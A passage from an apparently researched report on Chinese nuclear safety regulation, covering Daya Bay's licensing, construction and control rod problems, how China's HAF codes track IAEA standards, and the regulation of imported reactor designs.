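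By the time of the final report, manufacturers have made the parts, and the applicant can use their records to show that the dimensions match the drawings. One chapter now describes how staff will time the control rods as they drop, and another sets the longest drop time the licence will allow. Nobody can yet time a drop into the real core, because the lower part of each guide tube is part of the fuel assembly, and the fuel is still in storage.

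After fuel loading, the staff drop the control rod clusters and record how long they take to fall. They must also do this with the coolant pumps running, since the water flows upwards through the core and slows the rods. The results support the revised final report. If the rods are too slow, the applicant can repair them or repeat the accident calculations with a longer drop time, perhaps at lower power, and ask the regulator to accept the new result. Staff repeat the test during the plant's life, usually after refuelling, and the reactor may have to stay shut if the rods exceed the accepted time, which began as an assumption in the first report.

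### Hong Kong after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded while the partners in Guangdong were still negotiating. Daya Bay is about 50 kilometres from the urban areas of Hong Kong, according to the Security Bureau's *Where are the nuclear power stations at Daya Bay*. More than a hundred community groups took up the issue, and their petition is usually said to have drawn about a million signatures, roughly one Hong Kong resident in five.

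In a November 1986 report, the Hong Kong Government (1986) concluded that Chernobyl held no direct lessons for Western reactors of the type planned for Daya Bay. The Hong Kong Observatory's *Will the Chernobyl-type accident occur at the Daya Bay nuclear power stations?* gives sound physical reasons for distinguishing the two designs. Daya Bay's reactors lose power when they lose water, and they contain no graphite that could burn. But these differences address only part of the worry, because the operators at Chernobyl had switched off safety systems for a test, and a different type of reactor only partly protects against staff or managers who do that. One legislator, S. L. Chen, was very satisfied with the report, while Lee Yu-tai thought it was another public relations exercise.

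Most of the legislators' own demands concerned people and institutions. After fact-finding trips that summer, they had a list ready by 2 September 1986, which the Hong Kong Government (1986) passed to London. They wanted duties clearly divided between the Chinese ministries, so that those running nuclear plants did not also regulate them, and an advisory body on nuclear safety with members from Hong Kong. They wanted emergency plans for people living near the plant and agreements on sharing information across the border. They also wanted EDF to stay on under a technical assistance contract for as long as the plant ran.

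Another page of the list, in the FCO Hong Kong Department file, includes requests for an independent inspectorate, regular retraining for operators and visits by the IAEA's OSART teams after commissioning. The legislators had noticed that American operators spent one week in a simulator for every four to six weeks of normal work. They also wanted the Hong Kong shareholder to help manage the plant throughout its life.

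A delegation took these points to Beijing and had received replies by 23 September. The Hong Kong Government (1986) also forwarded these replies. Chinese officials agreed that the Hong Kong shareholder would take part in management at all levels for the life of the plant. They answered the points about the inspectorate and the division of duties by citing the NNSA, which they described as already independent. They promised a detailed emergency plan, following IAEA standards, within two to three years. They also gave technical assurances, including that the plant would have recombiners, which turn hydrogen back into water before it can explode.

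The delegation could not test much of this, because the NNSA had hardly begun its work. The British government was in no better position to do so. The FCO had drawn up terms of reference for comparing China's safety institutions with international standards, according to a paper in the FCO Hong Kong Department file. When a study by the UK Atomic Energy Authority arrived that autumn, the official who forwarded it to Hong Kong warned that it might not contain much concrete information, the department's records show.

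Some of the legislators' demands were met. They had also asked China to join the IAEA's two accident conventions, and China signed both that same month, though it would probably have done so anyway. EDF's *The Daya Bay Nuclear Power Plant* describes continuing assistance contracts with the station, much like those the legislators had asked for. By April 1993, before the first reactor started, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong Guangdong nuclear power station* (1993) file held a form for follow-up reports after an accident, with spaces for the water level in the core and the flow from the emergency pumps. The protest did not visibly affect the purchase, since the parties signed the main contracts in the same month as the Beijing visit.

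The legislators did not get their advisory body in 1986. By October 1987 they had a new reason to ask for one. That month an official in Hong Kong told the South China Morning Post that the government would help them if they pressed China for it, according to a press summary in the FCO Hong Kong Department file.

### The bars missing from the foundation

The reactor building of unit 1 stands on a thick raft of reinforced concrete, which the contractor, HCCM, poured in five layers. The layers have to act as one slab in an earthquake, so steel starter bars stick up from one layer into the next to help hold them together. HCCM completed the first layer on 11 September 1987. Three days later, while workers were placing steel for the second, staff of the joint venture and HCCM noticed that the starter bars were wrongly spaced.

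An investigation found that the first layer had only 260 of the 576 inclined starter bars it should have had. The joint venture explained, in a paper that the Hong Kong Government (1987) sent on, that the contractor had misread the drawing and left out the other 316. HCCM stopped placing steel. The joint venture then kept a hold point on the second layer, so nobody could pour it until the company's management agreed. The Hong Kong Government's *Implementation of Technical Solution for Non-conformance of Omitted Starter Rebars* (1987) set out the conditions for releasing the hold point for the directors.

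The public learned of the fault more than three weeks after its discovery, when a Hong Kong government spokesman confirmed on 9 October that the foundation did not entirely match the design. *China Reportedly Halts Construction of Nuclear Plant Near Hong Kong* (1987), a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, dated the stoppage to that Friday, although work on the raft had stopped in mid-September. The public was already suspicious of the plant, and the late disclosure probably damaged its trust as much as the fault did.

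Officials and critics then described the missing steel in different proportions. Tim Eggar, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that 316 of the more than 14,500 bars in the layer were missing, according to Hansard (1987). That is about 2 per cent. A Hong Kong legislator who was a civil engineer objected to this figure because it included bars that do a different job. Of the bars meant to tie the first two layers together at an angle, 55 per cent were missing. The joint venture judged the technical effect to be limited and planned to add steel to the second layer to make up for the shortfall.

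The engineers also had to find out whether the contractor had left anything else out, which was hard because the first layer of concrete had already set. According to a joint venture paper in the FCO Hong Kong Department file, they relied on photographs of sample areas and on quality control records. The best evidence was a complete check of the number, position and diameter of the bars in three layers of one of the raft's four outer segments. They had samples for the other three segments. These records came from the same quality control that had let the contractor pour concrete with 316 bars missing, so they were weaker evidence than the paper implied.

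Workers resumed pouring concrete on 7 November, after more than fifty days. That day the NNSA's deputy director, Shi Guangchang, discussed the case at a press conference in Beijing, according to a press summary in the FCO Hong Kong Department file. The duties of the NNSA's site inspectors included checking that builders followed the approved design, but staff of the joint venture and the contractor found the fault and stopped the work. In a good quality system, the builder should find its own mistakes first, but this system had missed its best chance to catch the fault, which was an inspection before the first pour.

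### Training, trial runs and start-up

The joint venture planned a staff of 690, including 170 engineers in operations, maintenance and safety. The core group of 115 engineers trained for more than three years. In China, they first studied reactor theory, English and French, and then learned technical language and the workings of pressurised water reactors from foreign instructors. They then went to France, where they trained on simulators and shadowed the staff of a French station. EDF gave those who passed a certificate like that of its own operators. Back at Daya Bay, they practised on a full copy of the control room. The NNSA then examined them. Its licences lasted two years, after which operators had to retrain and qualify again.

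EDF had up to 100 experts on site during construction. According to Chen and Li, EDF staff did most of the start-up testing on unit 1, and Chinese staff took the main responsibility for testing unit 2. This was a sensible way to hand over the work, but it meant that China's first test of the licensing procedure relied heavily on people who had done the same job in France.

IAEA teams reviewed the station on OSART missions before and after it started operating, according to the Chinese Government's 1998 report. The legislators had asked only for visits after commissioning. A mission before start-up lets the plant correct its procedures and training without shutting down, but the team can't yet see staff run the reactor. Only the NNSA's approval had legal force.

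Sources differ on when Daya Bay entered commercial operation, mainly because some use the dates when the reactors were first connected to the grid. Between grid connection and commercial operation, a station sells some electricity while its staff are still testing it. According to the IAEA's reactor database, unit 1 achieved its first chain reaction on 28 July 1993, connected to the grid on 31 August and entered commercial operation on 1 February 1994. Unit 2 connected on 7 February 1994 and entered commercial operation on 6 May. The Chinese Government's 1998 report gives the months of grid connection, August 1993 and February 1994, as the start of commercial operation.

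### Rods that fell too slowly

One of the reactors failed a test of its control rods within about a year of entering service. A senior technician told reporters that the plant would shut down for up to six weeks, according to The Moscow Times' *China Closes Reactor*. By May 1995 a British member of Parliament was asking about an "indefinite shutdown". The minister replied that the Hong Kong government had no part in running the plant day to day but was being kept informed (Hansard, 1995).

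Power Technology, a trade publication, reports that the reactor failed two tests of how fast its control rods dropped. Engineers blamed a new guide tube design, and Framatome agreed to change parts of the mechanism. The fault had not appeared at other Framatome plants.

This is the weak point of licensing by reference plant. Years of satisfactory rod drops at Gravelines were good evidence for the guide tubes there but much poorer evidence for a new tube. Reviewers comparing two plants can easily miss a small change to a tube, especially when the system around it is familiar and has a good record. The final safeguard was the test, which the staff carried out on the real rods.

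The shutdown was expensive. According to the World Nuclear Association, unit 1 was connected to the grid for 4,088 hours in 1995, less than half the year, and produced 3,724 gigawatt-hours, down from 5,917 the year before. Ordinary refuelling accounts for part of the lost time, and the press reports do not name the reactor with the faulty rods, but the drop suggests that it was unit 1. Rods that fall slowly still stop a reactor in most circumstances, and the plant had loans to repay, so it had a reason to argue that the safety margin was large enough, but it stayed shut for the repair.

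The regulator's share of the credit is less clear. The reports do not establish whether the NNSA ordered the shutdown or the plant chose it, and a reactor so close to Hong Kong, with the press watching, could hardly have kept running after a failed test became public. The Chinese side also had commercial leverage over Framatome because it was about to order two more reactors for Lingao, next to Daya Bay. According to Power Technology, the Chinese side made sure Framatome had fully solved the problem before signing the order.

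## How closely do Chinese rules follow the IAEA texts?

The limit on how long Daya Bay's control rods may take to fall came from the plant's own safety documents. The Chinese Government's 1998 report describes the hierarchy of rules that rank above such documents and apply to every plant. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee are at the top. State Council regulations, such as the one that gave the NNSA its powers in 1986, come next, followed by the rules of individual departments, which include the NNSA's codes. All of these bind operators, unlike the guides, which explain the codes and recommend methods.

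For a long time, China had few laws at the top of its hierarchy of nuclear safety rules. In 1998 it had a general law on environmental protection, while laws on atomic energy and radioactive pollution were awaiting approval. The legislature passed the pollution law in 2003, a nuclear safety law in 2017 and the atomic energy law only in September 2025. So for most of the programme's history, operators' technical duties came from codes drafted by the NNSA. This probably made it easier to follow the IAEA, since the NNSA could adopt a new text without waiting for the legislature.

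The binding texts have HAF numbers. In a list published by Nuclear Engineering International, numbers starting with 0 cover general matters such as supervision and emergencies, and those starting with 1 cover power plants, with HAF 101 for siting, HAF 102 for design and HAF 103 for operation. The 200s to 600s cover research reactors, fuel factories, waste, nuclear materials and equipment. The series includes texts of different legal rank, since HAF 001 is a State Council regulation and HAF 102 is an NNSA code. Guides have HAD numbers based on the code they explain, so HAD 102/02, on earthquakes, is a guide to HAF 102.

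According to the foreword to the National Nuclear Safety Administration's guide *Seismic Design and Verification of Nuclear Power Plants* (1996), an operator that departs from a guide must prove that the plant will still run normally and that staff and the public will face no improper risk.

Some technical standards are compulsory, such as GB 18871 (2002), China's basic standard for radiation protection. Engineering codes for a plant's systems and components are acceptable under the 1991 design code only if the regulator, the NNSA, approves them.

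A new code also affects plants that are already running, though less directly. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016) gives the procedure as Chinese officials described it. Operators compare their plants with the new code and, if they find a gap that calls for changes, send the NNSA a plan for approval. The NNSA can also order a change on the basis of experience, as it did with the screens over the containment sumps, which keep debris out of the emergency pumps. The 2010 IRRS review had recommended that China upgrade old plants as far as reasonably practicable.

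### Four versions of the design code

The table lists the four versions of the design code, each beside the IAEA design text that preceded it. It also includes the two latest versions of the operation code, for which the NNSA has named the texts it used as models.

| Chinese text | IAEA model | Lag | Evidence for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design code, 1986 | 50-C-D, 1978 | 8 years | NNSA officials named the NUSS codes as their source |
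| Design code, 1991 | 50-C-D (Rev. 1), 1988 | 3 years | Matching clauses and guide numbers |
| Design code (HAF 102), 2004 | NS-R-1, 2000 | 4 years | Dates, and the parallel case of the operation code |
| Design code (HAF 102), 2016 | SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), 2016 | Less than a year | Dates |
| Operation code (HAF 103), 2004 | NS-R-2, 2000 | 4 years | NNSA named the model |
| Operation code (HAF 103), draft of 2021 | SSR-2/2 (Rev. 1), 2016 | 5 years to the draft | NNSA named the model |

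The 1991 version does not name an IAEA source, but its footnotes suggest one. They refer readers to Chinese guides numbered HAF 0201 to HAF 0214, which match the IAEA's design guides D1 to D14 in subject. The IAEA's D2 covered fire protection, D6 the ultimate heat sink (the sea, river or air that finally takes up the plant's heat), D7 emergency power and D12 the containment. HAF 0202, 0206, 0207 and 0212 cover the same subjects. The pattern extends to guides on operation and quality assurance, so the drafters seem to have adopted the IAEA's whole arrangement of codes and guides.

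The dates are also consistent with China following the IAEA texts. The IAEA revised all its NUSS codes in 1988, and China reissued at least its codes on siting, design and quality assurance in 1991. The scope of the 1991 code follows the IAEA's wording at the time, covering stationary land-based plants with thermal reactors, which use slow neutrons.

The best evidence on the 2004 design code comes from the operation code of the same year. In a November 2021 note on the revision of the operation code, the NNSA explained that it had modelled the 2004 text on the IAEA's 2000 operation volume. The IAEA published its design volume alongside that one, so the NNSA very likely used it as the model for the design code.

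The IAEA then replaced its operation volume in 2011 and its design volume in 2012, but China revised neither code in response. According to the NNSA's note, its staff compared the 2011 operation text with the Chinese one and found that the IAEA had drawn on experience only up to 2010. The lessons of Fukushima were due in the next edition, so the NNSA decided to wait. The same reasoning probably applied to the design code.

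The IAEA published revised editions of both volumes in 2016. The new HAF 102 took effect on 26 October that year, according to a translation vendor's listing, *HAF102-2016 English PDF*. Chinese drafters could hardly have met that date without following the IAEA's drafts before publication. China revised the operation code far more slowly. The NNSA compared the texts in 2017, set up a working group in 2018 and published a draft for comment at the end of 2021.

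A plausible reason for the difference is that a design code sets what a new plant must contain, and China had 24 reactors under construction in 2016. Changes to operating rules were less urgent because the NNSA could fill gaps with trial policies. It issued one on probabilistic safety analysis in 2010 and later ones on extending operating licences, on maintenance and on managing risk when equipment is out of service. The NNSA conceded in its note that the code did not yet include ideas and experience gathered since 2004.

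### One failure at a time

The single-failure criterion requires that a safety function still work if any one part fails. In an example from the 1991 design code, if any two pumps can do a job, the designer installs three or four.

Clause 3.8.2 of that code defines the single-failure criterion. A set of equipment meets it if it can still perform its function after one random failure anywhere inside it, along with any further failures that the first one causes. Designers test this by assuming one random failure at a time until they have covered every set of equipment and every failure. A valve that closes without a signal counts as a failure too. Designers may leave a passive component, such as a pipe, out of the test if its quality is extremely high, but they must justify this for the whole time the plant would need the component after an accident.

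China's single failure criterion is worded almost the same as the one in the IAEA's 1988 code. The Chinese text treats further failures as an inseparable part of the single failure, a phrase that is close to a translation. In both texts, the criterion need not apply to very rare initiating events, to very unlikely consequences, or while equipment is out of service for a limited time for maintenance, repair or testing.

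The maintenance exception matters a great deal in a plant with only two emergency cooling trains, such as Daya Bay. If one train is under repair and the other fails, neither can cool the core. Under the 1991 wording, the designer may disregard this combination during the permitted repair time.

The IAEA tightened the wording of the single-failure criterion in its 2000 design volume. Departures from the criterion became exceptional, and the designer had to justify them in the safety analysis. The designer also had to assume the worst arrangement of equipment that the plant's operating rules permit, allowing for maintenance. A plant could still have two trains, but the applicant had to justify the permitted repair time. The designers of the EPR at Taishan went further and gave it four trains. They assumed that the accident itself could disable one, a random fault could disable another and a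 third might be under maintenance, leaving one to do the job.

The single-failure criterion appears in every version of the Chinese and IAEA texts, but its practical effect depends on a few lines about exceptions. A comparison of headings alone would miss this change to the exceptions. A four-year lag between the IAEA's text and the Chinese one could therefore matter for a plant that applied for its permit in between.

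### Accidents beyond the design

A severe accident goes beyond what the designers planned for and badly damages the core, usually because several safety systems fail together. The 1991 drafters used much weaker language for severe accidents than for the single-failure criterion, where they wrote *bixu* ("must"). In clause 3.5 they wrote that it would be appropriate to take severe accidents into account to a certain extent, and they used *ying* ("should") for the steps that follow.

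Under the code, designers should identify the chains of events that could lead to a severe accident and consider whether equipment could serve beyond its intended purpose, or whether temporary equipment could help. They should assess design changes that would make such an accident less likely or less harmful, and make those that would improve overall safety with reasonable effort. They should also write control room procedures. They may use realistic assumptions for this work, although the rest of the code calls for pessimistic ones.

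The hydrogen clauses show the effect of the weaker language. The code required the containment to have systems that keep hydrogen from exploding during "accident conditions", but its glossary excluded severe accidents from that term. When a core melts, the cladding produces far more hydrogen than after a pipe break that emergency cooling brings under control, so the binding clause covered the smaller amount. For the larger amount, the code said only that designers should consider suitable equipment in the containment design.

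The Chinese drafters probably took this caution from the IAEA, whose 1988 code was one of its first texts to include severe accidents in design. The agency later became stricter. Under its 2000 volume, designers "shall" consider severe accidents and make reasonably practicable changes. The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* requires them to work out "design extension conditions", accidents that are worse than the design basis or involve more failures. They must also ensure that the possibility of an early or large release is "practically eliminated".

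In its 2021 draft of the operation code, the NNSA follows the IAEA's new scheme for classifying plant states. It divides them into normal operation, expected disturbances, design basis accidents and design extension conditions, and splits the last into accidents without significant fuel damage and accidents in which the core melts. The IAEA's requirement and the Chinese category leave room for argument about which measures are practicable, but designers can no longer treat planning for a core melt as only a recommendation.

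Defence in depth went through a similar change. The 1991 code numbers three levels: preventing deviations, correcting them, and controlling the accidents that follow. It lists emergency plans and extra equipment against worse accidents as further, unnumbered measures. The IAEA made these the fourth and fifth levels in 2000. Under the 1991 code, if one level is missing, the presence of the others is not a sufficient basis for continuing to run the plant. This rule can be expensive for operators, because they cannot justify staying on the grid by pointing to the remaining levels. The IAEA has kept it in its later editions.

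### What the NNSA adds and leaves out

The NNSA has never simply translated the IAEA's volumes into law, though it easily could, since the IAEA published both its 2012 design volume and the 2016 revision in Chinese. Even the titles differ, because the IAEA's Chinese edition uses the ordinary term for a nuclear power station, while the later Chinese codes use a broader one, which in the State Council's 1986 regulation also covers plants that supply heat or steam.

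The note on the operation code is the best record of how the drafters decide what to include. They started with the existing Chinese text and adopted the new IAEA requirements that "fit national conditions". They then added results from Chinese supervision and incorporated a 1994 rule on refuelling, modifications and shutdowns. Ten of the fourteen main additions described in the note refer to an IAEA text, including those on chemical control of the reactor water, the management of ageing equipment and the condition of the control room.

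The other four additions came from elsewhere. The requirement that operators regularly test their physical protection grew out of Chinese practice. The method for weighing risks in decisions about a plant draws on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the NNSA's own trial policies. The last two carry over from the 1994 rule, and one of them applies after an emergency shutdown. If the plant exceeded a safety limit, or if the NNSA considers the shutdown important, the operator must find the root cause and act on it so that the restart is safe. The plant loses output for as long as the search takes, so the Chinese drafters were willing to adopt requirements that are expensive for operators.

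The drafters also removed a sentence from the 2004 code that let the company holding the licence delegate safe operation to the plant's managers. The 2021 draft gives the company full responsibility for nuclear safety, including managing the safety work of its designers, manufacturers, builders and other contractors. The drafters cited both China's nuclear safety law and the IAEA for this change.

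Omissions are harder to trace because the note describes what the NNSA adopted but does not list the IAEA requirements it judged unfit for national conditions. Some omissions may be trivial, for instance because another Chinese rule already covers the point, but "national conditions" can also be a euphemism for cost. A reader would have to compare the two volumes paragraph by paragraph to tell. The NNSA consulted 29 organisations, including power companies, on an early draft in 2020 and received 197 comments. A committee of experts later proposed 75 specific changes. The note does not identify who asked for what.

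Chinese rules can differ in wording from the IAEA texts without leaving a gap. The IAEA sorts facilities and activities into five categories for emergency planning, by the threat they pose. Chinese rules instead have separate requirements for power plants, fuel factories, radiological facilities and radiation sources. In 2016 the foreign reviewers accepted that these requirements covered the same matters in principle.

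### Guides, research reactors and fuel factories

The NNSA kept its codes for power plants fairly close to the IAEA's but fell further behind on the supporting texts. One example is a guide on managing changes to a plant's equipment. The Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center, the NNSA's technical arm, records that drafters wrote a first version in April 2004, based on an IAEA guide from 2001. Reviewers met in Beijing that June. The draft was still out for comment around 2022, the year the IAEA replaced the 2001 guide.

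The delay had practical effects. According to the Center, operators and regional inspectors meanwhile had no detailed criteria for deciding which modifications were important to safety. It says the existing rules did not separate important modifications with large effects from those with small ones, and were vague about temporary changes. Plants face these questions routinely, and the number of modifications was growing with the fleet.

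The 2010 reviewers recommended research reactor rules in line with the IAEA's requirements at the time. Six years later, the IAEA's follow-up team found that the NNSA had issued a trial classification and several drafts but wanted to wait for the IAEA's next edition before starting the main revision. The team left the recommendation open. Waiting for a better text made sense after Fukushima, but a regulator that waits for each new edition could delay its revisions indefinitely.

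The Chinese authorities had the IAEA's requirements for fuel factories translated and published them as a nuclear industry standard, which is a guidance document. Its wording is closer to the IAEA's than that of any other Chinese nuclear safety rule, but it gave inspectors less to enforce than a loose adaptation in a HAF code would have. The reviewers also left open their recommendation on fuel factory rules and a suggestion about supporting guides, because the detailed rules were still only planned, some for after 2020.

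For 2016 to 2020, the NNSA listed 179 rules and guides to write or revise. It expected to issue only 24 of them by 2020, largely complete another 90, and start work on the remaining 65. The two divisions that organised and researched the drafting apparently had four and seven people. *The Seventh National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (People's Republic of China, 2016) already took nine pages to list the country's laws, regulations and rules.

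### What the foreign reviewers checked

In 2010, IRRS reviewers asked the Chinese government for one document that covered all ten of the IAEA's fundamental principles, the top tier of its standards. China responded with a five-year plan for nuclear safety, and in 2016 the IRRS team looked for each principle in the plan and in the binding rules.

Most of the principles were present, explicitly or by implication, though often outside the plan. Article 7 of the 1986 regulation and the draft nuclear safety law both gave prime responsibility for a facility's safety to whoever runs it. The 2002 radiation standard included the principle that a facility is justified only if it does more good than harm. Only the protection of future generations was not stated anywhere, but the team counted it as implicitly covered because it judged that China's rules as a whole showed an intention to protect people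 "today and in the future".

This was a generous reading. Protecting future generations matters most in the handling of radioactive waste, which outlasts the companies that produce it, and a general intention to protect people doesn't establish how much a company must set aside for them. The same team urged China to adopt a national policy and strategy for waste as its reactor fleet grew. It also found that setting up funds to dismantle radioactive equipment was voluntary for operators of facilities other than nuclear power plants and fuel facilities. Neither finding proves that the missing sentence caused a gap, but both concern the subject it would have addressed.

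The reviewers closed another 2010 recommendation, that the NNSA should regularly review all its regulations, citing the NNSA's practice and its programme of 179 documents. In July 2025 a new team of 24 people spent twelve days in China and advised the NNSA to improve its processes so that updates of departmental rules, guides and standards are completed and align with the latest IAEA texts (IAEA, 2025). The emphasis on completion fits the history of the operation code and the guide on modifications, both of which spent years as drafts. Dong Baotong, the head of the NNSA, described the Chinese system at the time as one that "aligns with international standards while meeting national conditions".

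Close agreement between the texts is still useful because a Chinese inspector who finds a missing layer of protection can usually cite a binding rule that foreign colleagues would recognise, and can use the NNSA's power to stop the work. It also shows that the drafters read the IAEA texts carefully and, for power plants, generally updated China's rules within a few years of the IAEA's updates.

The codes leave most of the figures to the regulator. Under the 1991 design code, the NNSA approves the criteria for radiation protection and may set limits on how often a safety system can be unavailable. The code defines an "acceptable limit" as one that the national nuclear safety authority has accepted, and at Daya Bay the limits were French. Two countries could adopt the same code word for word, yet one could accept emergency pumps that fail ten times as often as the other's.

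## What did imported reactors and foreign engineering codes bring?

When the Chinese codes don't specify a figure, an imported reactor's design usually supplies one. Its designers have already sized the pumps and chosen the steel to satisfy their home country's regulator. They used an engineering code whose parts depend on one another, so a buyer can't easily use the reactor design with a different code.

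The wall of a reactor vessel is a simple example. The American ASME code gives the minimum thickness t of a cylinder under pressure as

t = P × R / (S − 0.5 × P)

where P is the pressure the vessel must withstand, R its inner radius and S the highest stress the code allows in the steel. For a vessel like those at Daya Bay, P is about 17.2 megapascals, R about 2 metres and S about 184 megapascals, so the wall has to be about 20 centimetres thick. If the code allowed only 150 megapascals, the wall would have to be 24 centimetres thick.

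ASME sets the allowed stress in the vessel's steel at a third of the breaking stress or two thirds of the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, whichever is lower. RCC-M, the mechanical volume of the French RCC codes, uses the same fractions for such a vessel. The Soviet-era code used to design Russia's reactors divides the breaking stress by 2.6 instead of 3, which can permit a thinner wall.

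That doesn't make the Russian vessel less safe. The margin has to cover flaws that inspectors miss, so it depends on the same code's rules for testing the steel, qualifying the welders and examining the welds. An engineer who combined the Russian stress limit with American weld inspections would have a vessel that neither code covers.

Once the NNSA accepts a foreign code into a plant's licensing basis, the approved edition usually stays there for decades, alongside the Chinese rules. An inspector with doubts about a weld at a Guangdong plant may therefore have to consult a French code.

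### Five imports

After Daya Bay, China bought reactors from four countries in little more than a decade.

| Plant | Construction began | Supplier | Main engineering code | Was the design already running elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling Ao 1 and 2 | 1997 | Framatome, France | RCC-M | Yes, at Daya Bay |
| Qinshan III | 1998 | Atomic Energy of Canada Limited | Canadian standards and ASME | Yes, at Gentilly 2 in Canada and elsewhere |
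| Tianwan 1 and 2 | 1999 | Atomstroyexport, Russia | Russian norms | Only older versions |
| Sanmen and Haiyang | 2009 | Westinghouse, United States | ASME | No |
| Taishan | 2009 | Areva and EDF, France | RCC-M | No |

In each case the Chinese owner applied for the licence and was responsible for the safety analysis report, while the vendor supplied most of the design and accident calculations behind it.

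Ling Ao was the easiest for the NNSA, which could for the first time start from a large reactor it had already licensed. China had considered other suppliers, but Chen and Li write that it turned to France again after the United States refused to cooperate. The main equipment for unit 1 came from Europe. For unit 2, Chinese factories made the steam generators, the pressuriser and the reactor internals, but not the reactor vessel or the main pumps. The Dongfang boiler factory in Sichuan sent its steam generators by road and then down the Yangtze by barge, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These parts had to meet RCC-M, so factories and welders far inland now worked to the French code.

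The Canadian reactors at Qinshan differ greatly from those at Daya Bay. They use heavy water to slow the neutrons, held in a large tank separate from the tubes that contain the fuel and coolant. If a pipe bursts, the coolant boils away but the tank stays full, and the chain reaction briefly speeds up instead of dying out. The design relies on two independent shutdown systems to stop it. American design criteria require natural feedback that counters a rise in power, so this behaviour makes a reactor hard to license under them. The NNSA accepted the design under its general, IAEA-based codes, but its reviewers had to understand an accident that could not happen in the same way at Daya Bay. Chinese engineers trained at Gentilly 2.

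The reactors imported for Tianwan went beyond what Chinese rules then required. The Russian designers provided four trains of safety equipment and a "core catcher", a vessel under the reactor to hold molten fuel, when China's 1991 design code mostly gave only advice on severe accidents. Siemens of Germany supplied the digital protection system. Six of the station's eight units are Russian designs. *China's nuclear sector moves from catching up to global leadership* (2026), a state media article, quotes a shift supervisor there as saying that Russian experts were needed to commission the first two units, but that Chinese staff commissioned units 3 and 4 on their own.

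The NNSA also worked with the Canadian and Russian regulators, but much less is publicly known about that work than about its work with the Americans.

Taishan has two EPRs, a large French design. Projects in Finland and France started earlier but finished later, so in 2018 Taishan had the world's first operating EPR. The NNSA could compare its review with those of other regulators through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, a body at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency for regulators assessing the same reactor. The regulators could share calculations, but when fuel failed at Taishan, there was no operating experience from an older EPR to draw on.

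### The AP1000 and the American regulator

Westinghouse's AP1000 cools its core after an accident mainly by gravity and natural circulation, without large emergency pumps. A memorandum between the US and Chinese governments, published by the US Department of Energy, supported the sale of AP1000 reactors for Sanmen and Yangjiang and the transfer of Westinghouse's technology. China built the pair planned for Yangjiang at Haiyang instead. Nuclear Engineering International reported that China also set up the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation to use foreign nuclear technology and develop its own.

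On 31 January 2007, two officials of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) met the NNSA in China to discuss the safety review. According to *Dunn Lee and Holahan Trip Report* (Dunn Lee, 2007), the Chinese side asked for copies of all NRC documents relevant to the AP1000 review, including its reviewers' questions and the answers they received. They also asked for the NRC's accident simulation programs, training places of three to six months, and American experts to join inspections in factories and on the building site. Finally, they wanted the NRC to comment on the NNSA's safety evaluations, both before construction and before fuel loading.

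Regulators rarely ask foreign counterparts to check their work. The request suggests that the NNSA didn't trust itself to review the design alone, but also that it wanted a real review, since a regulator that only meant to approve the application would be unlikely to invite experts who might find mistakes. The NNSA also had little time, as it planned to decide on the construction permit in less than two years. The NRC had worked that fast in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Dunn Lee, the Chinese meant to settle considerably more questions at the construction permit stage.

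In return, the NRC expected American inspectors to learn from China's AP1000 construction sites, because China would build the reactor well before the United States did. The two regulators signed a memorandum on 23 May 2007. Sharing computer programs took longer, because those for nuclear fuel were sensitive and probably needed approval from other parts of the American government. Tappert (2010), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, dates China's entry into the NRC's two programmes for sharing accident software to 2009. Access to the software mattered because a reviewer who checks a vendor's calculation with the vendor's own program is likely to repeat the program's errors.

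By March 2010, four NNSA staff were working at the NRC's headquarters and one at a regional office, according to Johnson's *Foreign Trip Report* (2010). Two American inspectors were about to join the NNSA's Shanghai office and the Sanmen site, one for three weeks and the other for three months. The visitors on Johnson's trip also trained NNSA staff to use the accident software. In May the two regulators extended the arrangement in the NRC's *Memorandum of Further Cooperation*, under which each paid for its own inspectors.

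Some American methods fitted poorly into the Chinese system. Johnson learned that the NNSA required Sanmen to carry out the NRC's "inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria", checks that show the finished plant matches its licence. In the United States, a single licence covers both building and running a reactor, and the company completes these checks instead of going through a second full review. China had kept its separate review before fuel loading, so the checks had no obvious place. Six months later, Tappert still found it "not clear" how China would implement them. Extra checks do no harm, but requiring them is little more than formal adoption unless someone decides what happens when a check fails.

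The NRC, the American regulator, had also not finished its review. It had certified the AP1000, but Westinghouse had since applied to change the design, and in 2010 the NRC was still examining the shield building, the heavy structure around the containment. The NNSA asked to be kept informed of the NRC's technical findings while work at Sanmen was already under way. A test of the reactor's new coolant pumps near Pittsburgh had slipped from December 2009 to May 2010. For Daya Bay, such matters had been settled at the reference plant before China bought the reactor.

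In a September 2010 slide, Tappert said that the NNSA's review of the AP1000 design "relies on the work done by the NRC". He was an American official, and the NNSA might have described its own part more generously, but his summary fits what the Chinese had asked for in 2007. In the same slide, he called China the proving ground for the technology and noted that American applicants would use the detailed design completed for Sanmen. Years later, according to Chinese state media, a technician from Sanmen helped fix persistent equipment problems at Vogtle, the AP1000 station in Georgia.

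### A hundred thousand pages from Framatome

China developed its own large reactors from the ones it bought from France, but the Daya Bay sale included very little technology transfer. Chen and Li write that when the owner's engineers commented on equipment EDF bought for the supporting facilities, EDF's staff had to approve the comments before the suppliers saw them.

Nuclear Engineering International lists the separate contracts that covered the transfer. In 1992, Framatome agreed to transfer the technology for the whole nuclear island to the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the successor of the old nuclear ministry. A 1995 agreement with what is now China General Nuclear (CGN), the group that grew out of Daya Bay, added construction, start-up, licensing, operation and the manufacture of advanced equipment. A 1997 agreement helped a Chinese construction company at Ling Ao, and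 a 1999 agreement covered 18-month fuel cycles. By about 2001, Framatome had handed over more than 100,000 pages and more than 10,000 drawings, along with the related computer programs.

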